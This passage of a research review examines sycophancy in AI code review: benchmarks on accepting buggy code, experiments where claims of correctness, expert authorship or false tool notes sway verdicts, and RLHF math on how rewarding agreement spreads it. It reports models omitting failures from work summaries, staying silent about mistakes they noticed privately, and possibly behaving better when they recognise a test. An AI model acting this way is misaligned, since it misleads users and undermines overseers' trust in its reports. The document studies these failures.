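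Models differ widely in how often they reject correct programs, which the averages don't show. On the audited labels, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9% of correct programs with the verdict-only prompt, and GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8%. Stronger models may reject fewer correct programs. With the explain-and-fix prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Whether the models found the actual bug

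A model can reject a buggy program for the wrong reason, so Farrag had other language models compare each explanation with the known defect. In 99.5% of correct rejections, the explanation identified the defect. For example, Claude Haiku rejected a function for the greatest common divisor after tracing the inputs 35 and 21. The function called itself with 14 and 21, then again with the same values, so it would never finish. Haiku's repair moved the remainder to the other argument and passed the tests. Across all correct rejections, 93.1% of the proposed repairs passed.

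The low false acceptance rate therefore reflects real bug detection, at least on these programs. The judges were language models, and Farrag did not compare their decisions with those of human readers. But the judges correctly classified 60 difficult control cases, half of which were explanations rewritten to attribute the bug to a line that did not contain it.

### The same test on hardware designs

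Mahmud (2026) ran a similar test in *RTLReviewBench* on Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The benchmark has 114 specifications, each with one correct and one buggy design, and a model sees only one design at a time. In 97 of the pairs, the bug is a real mistake by a code-writing model. Engineers inserted the other 17 bugs by hand.

Eleven of the twelve models accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy designs. False rejection rates ranged from 1.8% to 58.8%. The table shows six of the models, with d' calculated from Mahmud's rates. Each rate is based on 114 designs, so one more error changes it by almost a percentage point.

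| Model | False acceptance | False rejection | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 0.9 |

GPT-4.1 accepted fewer buggy designs than Claude Haiku 5.5, but it was a much worse reviewer because it also rejected most of the correct designs. A test with only buggy designs would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.1 higher.

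Mahmud also checked whether the models' explanations cited the real defect. Across all models, 94% of correct rejections did. Of the buggy designs, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% but correctly explained the defect in only 41%.

Some models accepted buggy code and then identified the bug in their explanation. The default prompt required the verdict before the reason, and in 15 replies the reason contradicted the verdict. In one, Gemma 4 called a design correct and then explained that it computed XOR when the specification required the opposite, XNOR. When Mahmud asked for the reasoning first, all 15 verdicts were right. So a model can accept a bug it is able to detect just because it has to answer before working through the code.

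The prompt was not entirely neutral because it included the instruction "Do not assume that syntactically valid code is functionally correct." This is nearly the opposite of saying that the code is correct, and it may have led the models to accept buggy code less often and reject correct code more often.

### What short programs leave out

Farrag's programs are short, self-contained functions with written requirements, and Mahmud's designs are 6 to 134 lines long. In ordinary work, whether a change is correct may depend on other files or on unwritten decisions. The Django patches in Shen and colleagues' study are closer to ordinary work.

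The bugs can also be unusually easy to spot. For 42 of the hardware designs, Mahmud tested both a real mistake by a code-writing model and an artificial bug made by changing a single operator or value. Across the twelve models, the real bug was missed in 28 of 504 cases (5.6%) and the artificial one in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that an artificial bug stands out because it changes one visible token, while a real one is part of model-written code that looks right. Many of the bugs in Farrag's programs are planted too, so a false acceptance rate of 1% may understate how often assistants miss mistakes that programmers make themselves.

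The benchmarks are also public, so a model that saw the correct version of a program in training might notice that the buggy version differs from it without working out what the code does. Mahmud raises this possibility and reports that models scored higher on the older designs than on the newer ones, although the two groups also differ in size.

A more important limitation for the senior engineer's message is that assistants in these studies were asked directly whether the code is correct. The engineer asks only for a docstring, so the assistant has to decide whether to look for bugs and whether to mention any it finds.

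### When nobody asks about bugs

Anthropic has tested this kind of unprompted warning and published the results in its system cards, which describe a model's testing before release. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) includes four relevant tests.

In the test of flawed results, the user asks Claude to analyse data, either with a small existing program or with new code. A few data points are faulty, and the existing program handles them badly, for instance by counting a broken measurement as 0, which distorts an average. Claude passes if it notices the problem and fixes it before reporting a number. The models tested most often failed by noticing that the code looked questionable but reporting the number anyway. Claude Opus 4.5 was especially prone to this, while Opus 4.8 never reported a false number.

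The test of code summaries gives the model the record of a programming session that did not fully succeed, for example because some tests fail or a feature the user requested is missing. The record presents the work as Claude's own, and the user asks for a summary without asking about problems. Opus 4.8 left out important failures 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a five-fold reduction, but by these figures it is more than seven-fold.

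The test of lazy investigation uses small programs with misleading code. For example, a function caps one of its inputs, and Claude has to work out what value another part of the program will use. Opus 4.8 answered every question correctly. Opus 4.7, the next best model, was wrong 25% of the time. The test mainly measures whether a model reads the code instead of guessing from names. A model would have to do the same to notice that a function named `median` does not return the median.

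In a test of overconfidence, the user quotes a teammate's example command for an unfamiliar tool, and the example contains a subtle error. Claude should check it with the tools provided instead of just confirming it. Opus 4.8 scored close to the maximum of 5.

No user in these tests claims expertise or says that faulty code is correct, though two of the tests come close. Some of the summary requests begin with praise ("Looks like you did a great job!"), but it is for work Claude supposedly did, and Anthropic's written results do not separate these requests from the neutral ones. In the overconfidence test, the user passes on somebody else's mistake, which may suggest that the user trusts it. The test has no version in which nobody seems to trust the example, so we can't tell from the score whether that trust had any effect.

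Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, repeats some of these tests. Opus 5 identified the problem in every instance of the flawed-results test, as Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 had. It also scored close to the maximum on a test in which a teammate gives Claude a command that would not have worked and asks for something similar. The name "lazy investigation" now refers to a different test, of whether Claude shuts a healthy machine out of a computing cluster after a careless diagnosis. Opus 5 made the right decision every time. The card does not list a code-summary test.

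*Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a blog post by the company Digital Applied, gives later figures for the summary test from Anthropic's June system card. It reports dishonest summaries at a rate of 4.6% for the new models and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figures are second-hand, and the June test may differ from the one in May.

If the figure for Sonnet 4.6 is right, a model that catches nearly every bug when asked may still leave out many problems when it isn't asked. The same model accepted only 2.6% of buggy designs when Mahmud asked for a verdict. The two results can't be compared directly, because one task involved session records and the other circuit designs, and some of the "failures" were design decisions that nobody had approved.

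There are reasons to be cautious about the perfect scores. Anthropic calls the May tests relatively simple "toy" evaluations and says they are shorter than the long sessions in which Claude is most likely to fail in this way. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of a separate set of audits. In 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

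OpenAI and Google appear to publish less about their own tests. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's system card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's, and in *Claude Opus 4.5* he complained that Google had described tests of Gemini 3 Pro without giving many of the results. Neither comment is specifically about reporting bugs. Between them, Farrag and Mahmud tested OpenAI and Google models, but they only asked for verdicts.

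### What a low baseline rules out

Suppose a model accepts 1% of a set of buggy programs when the user only asks whether they are correct, and 20% when the user says they are. Inability to find the bugs can explain very few of the additional acceptances, because the model flagged nearly all of those bugs without the claim. Inability was much harder to rule out with older models. Mistral Small 3.1, for example, accepted 40% of the buggy QuixBugs programs in Jin and Chen's test when nobody vouched for them.

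Chance cannot explain a rise of that size either. In Farrag's study, the models answered 3,341 requests twice because two computer processes overlapped, and the verdict changed in 88 cases (2.6%). So if only 2 or 3% of verdicts changed when someone vouched for the code, the vouching might have had no effect.

It would also be unreasonable for the model to trust the user that much. For a reviewer with a d' of 4.1, as on Farrag's corrected labels, a claim that lowers the probability of a bug from 0.5 to 0.4 justifies raising c by only about 0.1. That would raise false acceptance from 1.0% to about 1.3% and lower false rejection from 3.7% to about 3.0%.

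When a model accepts buggy code that the user has called correct, a low baseline does not show whether the model noticed the bug and kept quiet or checked the code less carefully because of the claim. A baseline also applies only to the type of request used to measure it. If a model wrongly accepts 1% of buggy code when asked for a verdict, that rate does not show how often it would warn a user who asked only for a docstring.

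## Controlled experiments: adding a claim that the code is correct or expert-written

Several experiments compare a model's verdicts on the same code with and without a claim that the code is correct or expert-written. Ideally, a chat user would make the claim, but most experiments so far put it in a code comment, the task instruction, or the output of an analysis tool. In some newer experiments, a user is confidently wrong but suggests a bad fix instead of vouching for finished code.

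### A comment that says "correct code"

Moon, Hwang and colleagues ran one of the simplest such tests in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site, with one correct and one wrong submission per problem. They deleted the existing comments and asked six models whether each program solved its problem. Then they added the comment "correct code" at the top of every program and asked again.

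With the comment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on wrong Java programs fell from 84.8% to 65.5%, while its accuracy on correct ones rose from 61.7% to 79.3%. The table shows the Java results for four models as error rates. In each cell, the first figure is without the comment and the second is with it. The study reports only accuracies, so d' and c are calculated from those.

| Model | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | d' | c |
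|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% → 49.0% | 13.5% → 8.2% | 1.4 → 1.4 | 0.4 → 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.8% → 42.0% | 17.3% → 10.3% | 1.5 → 1.5 | 0.2 → 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.2% → 34.5% | 38.3% → 20.7% | 1.3 → 1.2 | −0.4 → 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% → 42.0% | 45.2% → 20.1% | 0.9 → 1.0 | −0.3 → 0.3 |

With the comment added, all four models accepted more wrong programs and rejected fewer correct ones. They told the two apart about as well as before, but needed more evidence to reject a program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been too strict without the comment, so its gains on correct programs almost cancelled its losses on wrong ones. Its overall accuracy fell just one point, from 73% to 72%, which would have hidden the effect if reported alone.

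Some leniency might be reasonable if the comment were informative. By the formula for the best c, Claude's shift would be justified if programmers wrote "correct code" about twice as often on correct programs as on wrong ones, which seems a lot to infer from two words. In the experiment, every program had the comment, so it carried no information, although that wouldn't be apparent from seeing one program at a time.

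A model can also accept more wrong code without any claim that the code is correct. When Moon and colleagues replaced the variable names with random 24-letter strings, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 48.2% of wrong Python programs, up from 36.5%. The "correct code" comment had exactly the same effect. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Java, the random names had about half the effect of the comment. So a rise in acceptance after a comment doesn't prove that the claim itself caused it.

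The researchers also tested whether a model would resist the comment better if it wrote test cases before judging, but only with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python. Writing tests first weakened the bias but didn't remove it. The comment lowered accuracy on wrong programs by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, and still raised accuracy on correct programs by about 8 points.

These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and their d' on the Java programs was at most about 1.5. Farrag found a d' of about 4.1 for newer models, though on different programs. If a newer model that accepts 1.0% of buggy programs without the comment raised c as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, it would accept about 4% with the comment. If it instead treated the comment as evidence of the same strength as Claude did, c would rise by only about 0.2 and it would accept about 1.6%, because the same evidence shifts c less when d' is higher.

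There is some direct evidence that newer models resist comments meant to mislead them. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites a test by Thornton in which such comments had no significant effect on frontier models. The test had only 100 samples, so it could easily have missed an effect of a few points.

### Comments that misdescribe the code

A false comment can also make a model misunderstand the code. In *CODECRASH*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to predict the output of short Python programs. They then inserted comments that contradicted the code. In the median example, such a comment might say that the function averages the two middle values. The models did not have to accept or reject the code, so greater leniency cannot explain a lower score.

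Accuracy fell by an average of 13.5 percentage points with false comments and 13.3 when the program printed similar false messages. Plausible but wrong hints about the program's behaviour lowered it by 11.1 points. The effects differed widely between models. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programs people wrote for coding problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 points with false comments and 32 with the hints, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34 with false comments and 13 with the hints.

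In this part of the study, the models had to answer almost immediately, so they had little room to work through the code. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the harm but did not remove it. Three reasoning models were also less affected by most of the changes, although they used two to three times as many tokens to resolve the contradictions.

These results suggest that a false description can lower d' as well as raise c, at least in a model that answers without tracing the code. But the phrase "correct code" doesn't describe how a program works, and Moon and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning. These two differences may explain why d' hardly changed in their test.

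### Claims about who wrote the code

In Moon and colleagues' test, comments implying that an expert wrote the code had very little effect on accuracy. For the four models in the table, these comments lowered accuracy on wrong programs by at most 4.3 percentage points in any of four languages, and sometimes raised it. Comments implying that a beginner wrote the code, such as "I'm new to coding", had a larger effect, cutting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on correct JavaScript programs from 67.2% to 48.4%.

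Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, put the code author's reputation in the task instruction instead. They asked eight models whether functions contained a security vulnerability, a bug that an attacker can exploit. Their main dataset has 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions, each paired with a benign counterpart. One prompt described the author as a principal security engineer who used to work at Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws. Another described the author as a newly hired junior developer.

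The researchers say they did not study sycophancy, because sycophancy requires a user who states a belief. Their prompts give information about the code, but no user says the code is safe.

For four of the five open models, attributing the code to an expert lowered the detection rate by about 7 to 17 points compared with the neutral prompt. Attributing it to a junior author raised the rate by at most 7 points. Detection rates for the three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) differed by less than 5 points between the two attributions, and GPT 5.2 found slightly more vulnerabilities when the code was attributed to the expert.

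Claude's average detection rate barely changed, but some of its individual verdicts did. It missed 12 vulnerabilities only when told the expert wrote the code and 15 only when told the junior developer did. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposite effects that cancel out. Random variation could produce the same pattern, though, and the difference between Claude's two detection rates was not statistically significant.

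The author's reputation mattered more when the vulnerability was harder to see. The average effect was 17.0 points for types that require reasoning about the state of the program, such as division by zero, and 8.6 points for types with a recognisable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice. This may help explain why reputation mattered more here than in Moon and colleagues' comments, since reputation can influence the verdict more when the code alone leaves it uncertain. But the two studies also differ in where they put the claim and how impressive they made the expert.

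*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of users' claims about their own expertise, but with multiple-choice questions on academic subjects rather than code. Seven models, each with about 7 billion parameters, answered questions after the user stated a belief in a wrong answer. On average, they chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time. Agreement barely changed when the user claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert such as a professor, varying by at most 4.4 percentage points for any one model.

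Wang and colleagues' results suggest that "I'm a senior engineer" would add little to "this is tested". But the models they tested were small and old, and some, such as Pythia and OPT, were base models, which may just repeat a letter already in the prompt. The frontier models that Shapira and colleagues tested followed a source more often when it seemed credible or had a better record. Credentials may therefore influence current assistants more than Wang and colleagues' results suggest.

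### Earlier verdicts and the wording of the task

"This is tested" is more like a report of an earlier check than a claim about the code's author. Shahriar and colleagues tested two such reports, one that an automated security analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE", and one that the code had passed or failed security checks before merging. They also varied the task, asking models either to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify potential violations.

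The table gives the results for the C and C++ functions. Each figure is the detection rate with the alarming context minus the rate with the reassuring context, in percentage points. A negative figure means the model found more vulnerabilities when the context was reassuring.

| Model | Junior or expert author | Marked vulnerable or safe | Failed or passed checks | Find violations or verify compliance |
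|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | 28.1 | 10.1 | 16.9 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 | −9.3 | −0.5 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 4.3 | 7.8 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16.9 | 25.4 | 16.6 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.6 | 40.9 | 20.4 | 29.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.6 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 15.0 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 23.5 | −9.4 | 21.6 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 21.6 | 27.7 | 9.7 | 30.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was almost unaffected by who was said to have written the code but strongly affected by an explicit earlier verdict. Its detection rate was 28 points lower when the prompt said an earlier analysis had found the code "SAFE" than when it said the analysis had reported a vulnerability. The "SAFE" verdict accounts for only part of that gap, since it lowered the rate by 12.0 points compared with the neutral prompt. Telling the model that the code had passed checks lowered the rate by only 2.3 points.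 GPT 5.2 showed the opposite effect, finding fewer vulnerabilities when an earlier analysis had reported one.

Shahriar and colleagues measured the gap in detection rates between the alarming and reassuring versions as a share of the neutral detection rate. Averaged over all models, languages and wordings, the gap was 18.4% for the code author's reputation, 33.2% for framing and 23.5% for earlier verdicts. These figures don't show how much reassurance alone would lower detection, because they don't compare the reassuring version with the neutral one.

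Framing includes the wording of the task and a sentence about consequences. The reassuring sentence said that correctly identifying safe code "keeps the development pipeline running smoothly" and avoids delays from false alarms. It contains no information about the code under review, but on average it lowered detection in the C and C++ functions by 25 points compared with the neutral framing. The word "just" in the senior engineer's request may have a similar effect by suggesting that a bug report would be a nuisance.

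### Fewer flags or worse judgment?

Shahriar and colleagues conclude that context changes how willing a model is to flag code, but not how well it tells vulnerable code from safe code. Across 48 combinations of model, context and wording, each one-point rise in the detection rate came with a rise of about one point in the false alarm rate.

This supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because the models could hardly tell vulnerable functions from safe ones to begin with. Half of the C and C++ functions were vulnerable, so about 50% of the flags would be correct if a reviewer flagged functions at random. Across the conditions, 49% to 55% of the models' flags were correct. A reviewer whose d' is close to zero flags vulnerable and safe code at nearly the same rate, so the two rates have to rise and fall together. Moon and colleagues' results are better evidence on this point, since their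 models had some ability to discriminate that could have declined.

The researchers also argue that the models were not using the context sensibly. They reason that a closer look at safe code should not reveal a vulnerability, so a junior author should not increase false alarms. But a reviewer who can't settle the question by reading the code has reason to be more suspicious of an author who makes more mistakes, and will therefore flag more code, both safe and vulnerable. Whether the models used the context sensibly depends on how much suspicion the author's record justifies, which the study did not measure.

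The explanations give a stronger reason to doubt the models. GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions when the prompt said an expert wrote them, but not when it said a junior developer did or under the neutral prompt. It identified the real vulnerability in two of them, was partly right in two and was wrong in five. The sample is small, and the models had to explain themselves in at most ten words, but most of the extra detections did not come from understanding the bug.

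### When a tool says the code is fine

A user who says "this is tested" may be relying on a tool that is wrong or that checked something else. Fahad, Asif and Tawhid tested a claim like this in *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*. The paper is about code smells, such as methods that are too long, and a program with a code smell can still work correctly.

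In one condition, the task instruction included the false claim that the code had "passed a static analysis tool with 0 warnings". (Static analysis examines code without running it.) In another, the instruction was written as if by a user who was "100% confident" that the code was clean, and a third included the claim that the code followed all the usual design principles. With the false tool result, the models found at most 4% of the real smells in seven of the eight combinations of model and smell, and 18% in the eighth. Across all three conditions, 38% to 73% of verdicts differed from those given with the neutral prompt.

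Every misleading prompt also included an instruction to answer "none", so a model that did so may have accepted the claim or just followed the instruction. The two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, were also small and old.

The flip rates are especially hard to interpret. For the smell called feature envy, where a method depends too much on another class, Qwen missed every real case under all of the misleading prompts and changed 127 of 175 verdicts each time. It seems to have answered "none" for every sample. Only 42 samples in the full dataset have this smell, so at least 85 of the 127 changes must have corrected a false alarm.

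Liu and Gao designed a cleaner test, in which the models were not told to give a particular answer. They wrote an analysis tool for C and C++ and gave its notes to 11 model configurations from four Chinese vendors. The notes were about pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one repaired. They included false assurances that the missing safety check was present in the vulnerable function, and false alarms that it was missing from the repaired one. A model could refute either by reading the code. According to one note, for example, line 12 checked a value, but that line was just `return -1;`.

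False assurances significantly lowered detection in five of the 11 configurations, by 11 to 19 points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration. With DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, a false alarm raised accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model searched for the check and found it.

The drops may overstate the effect of a false assurance on its own, because they are measured against true notes, which often pointed out the problem. For deepseek-chat, true notes raised detection by about 6 points compared with no notes, although this was not statistically significant. Its 11-point drop might therefore have been only about half as large if measured against a prompt without notes.

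If notes only changed how readily models flag code, false assurances and false alarms should be about equally persuasive. Liu and Gao fixed their prediction in advance and tested this on seven models. False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 11 points on average, while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". This is evidence that notes do more than change how readily models flag code, at least when the notes make specific claims that a model can check.

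The models' answers suggest why. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the claims in the false alarms and 76% of those in the false assurances. It could usually tell that an assurance was false, but often didn't check while reviewing the function.

Part of the difference may still be that confirming a check is missing is harder than finding one that exists. On 57 pairs of functions, deepseek-chat refuted every false claim for 48 of the repaired functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones. The models also varied, with Qwen-plus disputing false assurances more often than false alarms. False assurances did not mislead it on the first set of functions but lowered its detection by 11 points on a later set.

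A user who says "This is tested" is also giving an assurance. If assistants treat it as these models treated the tool's assurances, it could stop them from looking for a bug they would find if asked. The senior engineer's claim is also vaguer than the tool's notes, since it doesn't identify a line to check.

### Users who suggest the wrong fix

*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested what happens when the claim does come from a user. The experiment used agents, which can edit files and run code instead of only replying in a chat. Another model saw the correct solution to each task and wrote a plausible but wrong suggestion, such as "I think the issue is in..." followed by the wrong place. The researchers added this suggestion to the user's request. It was not an order, and the rest of the request still described the real problem.

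The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed without and with the wrong suggestion. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro consist of software engineering tasks in existing projects, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% → 75.5% | 71.0% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 61.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% → 64.0% | 57.5% → 48.0% | 76.5% → 58.0% |
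| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2% → 68.8% | 53.8% → 37.2% | 67.4% → 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0% → 70.8% | 53.8% → 42.8% | 68.5% → 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8% → 71.4% | 61.5% → 63.0% | 67.4% → 53.9% |

Performance fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The models are from 2026, so the problem is not limited to old or weak ones. The vendors are hard to rank because Claude and GPT worked on only a sample of some benchmarks. Also, on Terminal-Bench, the Gemini models received suggestions they had written themselves, while Claude and GPT received suggestions from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

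On SWE-bench Verified, the wrong suggestion replaced any suggestion in the original bug report. Some of the original suggestions were probably helpful, so losing them may explain part of the drop. The test also has no correct suggestions, so an agent could do well by ignoring everything the user suggests.

Being able to run code seems to limit the damage, and a chat assistant that can't run it lacks this protection. When Wu and colleagues told agents to always follow the wrong suggestion on SWE-bench Verified, the agents still completed 50.2% to 60.6% of the tasks because they ran tests and corrected themselves.

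The researchers had a language model classify the cases in which agents went along with the suggestion. Depending on the agent, 54% to 89% of these cases involved accepting the suggestion as fact without examining it. Appeals to the user's authority explained only 2% to 10%. Claude Opus 4.8 voiced doubts but complied anyway in 19% of its cases, a higher share than any other agent. An agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced it, but these results suggest that agents more often fail to check a suggestion than knowingly give in.

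Jaiswal and colleagues give examples of this failure, although the models they tested mostly recognised a wrong diagnosis when asked about it separately. In one example, the program crashes when it needs to turn around because it calls a method `to_back` that is actually named `to_backt`. The wrong diagnosis places the bug in the code that turns right. A model that follows it rewrites that code and leaves the typo, so the program now has two bugs.

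In a follow-up, the researchers ran up to five more rounds of repair on programs that the wrong diagnosis had made worse. In each round, the model saw a failing test and received a new wrong diagnosis. The models' recovery rate did not improve over the rounds. The test included only cases where a model had already been misled, so it doesn't show how often models get stuck in general.

These models used little or no extended reasoning. Jaiswal and colleagues tested higher levels of reasoning only when the models worked without an outside diagnosis, so we don't know whether more reasoning would have helped them reject a wrong diagnosis.

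A user's mistaken doubts can also mislead a model. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how often a model wrongly changes its verdict on a patch after a user wrongly criticises the patch. The rates for five models ranged from 8.9% to 28.4%. An assistant that gives in to a user who says buggy code is correct may therefore give in to one who says correct code is broken. Both would look like sycophancy, but a test with only one kind of user might not distinguish this from a general tendency to accept or reject code.

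A model may notice a user's mistake but not mention it. Wu and colleagues examined this in simulated customer service conversations where the user asks for something that won't solve the problem or that the rules forbid. On average, the agents recognised what was wrong with the request in their private reasoning in 92.1% of conversations. In 23% to 34% of those conversations, depending on which of three Gemini models was used, the agent never told the user. These conversations were not about code, but a programmer who asks only for a docstring likewise couldn't tell that the assistant had noticed a bug if it didn't mention it.

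## Reward studies: why training on approval could teach agreement

An assistant may fail to mention a mistake it has detected because training rewarded it for agreeing. The usual explanation is that some of the people who compare replies during training prefer one that agrees with the user, even when the user is wrong. The reward model, which learns to predict their choices, then gives agreeing replies higher scores, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more common. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation, but mostly with factual questions rather than code.

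### How a reward changes a model's habits

RLHF usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. In theory, the best possible trained model gives reply y to prompt x this probability:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability, r(x, y) is the reward, and Z(x) is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large β keeps the trained model close to the starting one, and a small β lets the reward change it more. (Some papers define β as the inverse of this.)

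Suppose a starting model accepts a bug 30% of the time when the user vouches for the code, and warns about it the other 70%. If accepting earns 0.5 more reward than warning and β is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of acceptance by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4. The odds go from 3:7 to about 22:7, so the model accepts the bug about 76% of the time. If warning earns 0.5 more instead, acceptance falls to about 5%.

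| Acceptance after training (30% before) | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting earns 0.5 more | 41% | 76% | 98% |
| Warning earns 0.5 more | 21% | 5% | 0.3% |

Reward models usually assume that the difference between two replies' rewards determines how often people prefer one to the other. In the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.5 means that people choose the accepting reply 62% of the time. With a small β, training on this mild preference produces a large change in behaviour.

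### What raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence about raters. It analysed 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 described how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used these features to predict the workers' choices. The statistical model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

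When other features were equal, a reply that matched the user's beliefs was more likely to win. Matching was consistently one of the most predictive features, though truthful replies also had an advantage. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but even a 56% preference for acceptance would raise the rate in the example above from 30% to 53% at β = 0.25.

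Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They compared its scores for corrections and for persuasive replies that agreed with a user who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. The model scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without fact-checking tools also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. If preference models treat code similarly, "this function has a bug" would score lower than a warning that shows the function wrongly returning 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4].

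A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how strongly each reply endorsed them. The study covered hh-rlhf and two newer datasets, Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on replies, and Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

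| Type of claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | 15.1 | 11.5 | 3.1 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | 8.6 | 7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, about moral or personal matters | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

In hh-rlhf and Community Alignment, raters favoured agreement more when the claim was valid. This weakens the case that people simply reward flattery, although Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral and personal claims. The study has no separate category for code.

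If most of the code that users call correct really is correct, raters will often be right to prefer a reply that agrees. A reward model trained on these sound judgments may learn to score agreement highly even when the code is wrong, as with the faulty median function. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility for valid claims in general, but they didn't train models on the data to test it.

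Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person may believe the misconception in the prompt. For example, a senior engineer who believes the median function is correct might mark down an accurate warning as a false alarm, while an independent rater who ran the function on an even-length list would not.

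### When optimization increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia show that training makes a model agree more on a given prompt exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for the starting model's agreeing replies than for its corrections. The size of the change also depends on how uncertain the starting model was. The same reward difference and β that took acceptance from 30% to 76% would take it from 1% to about 7%, and a model that never accepts the bug would not change.

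The condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards when β is large, but a few very high rewards can decide the outcome when β is small. Suppose accepting the median bug always earns 0.5. Warnings usually earn 0, but one in 20 includes an input that convincingly shows the code failing, and earns 2. Warnings then average 0.1, and with β = 1 training raises acceptance from 30% to 35%. With β = 0.25, acceptance falls to 2% because training strongly favours the rare warnings that earn 2.

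For similar reasons, accepting replies can have a lower average reward than warnings even when raters choose them more often. Suppose raters choose the accepting reply 60% of the time in nine out of ten comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the warning is especially good. They choose accepting replies 54% of the time overall, but a reward model that fits their choices exactly would give those replies a slightly lower average reward than the warnings.

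The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using trivia questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with three open reward models. Correction had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40%.

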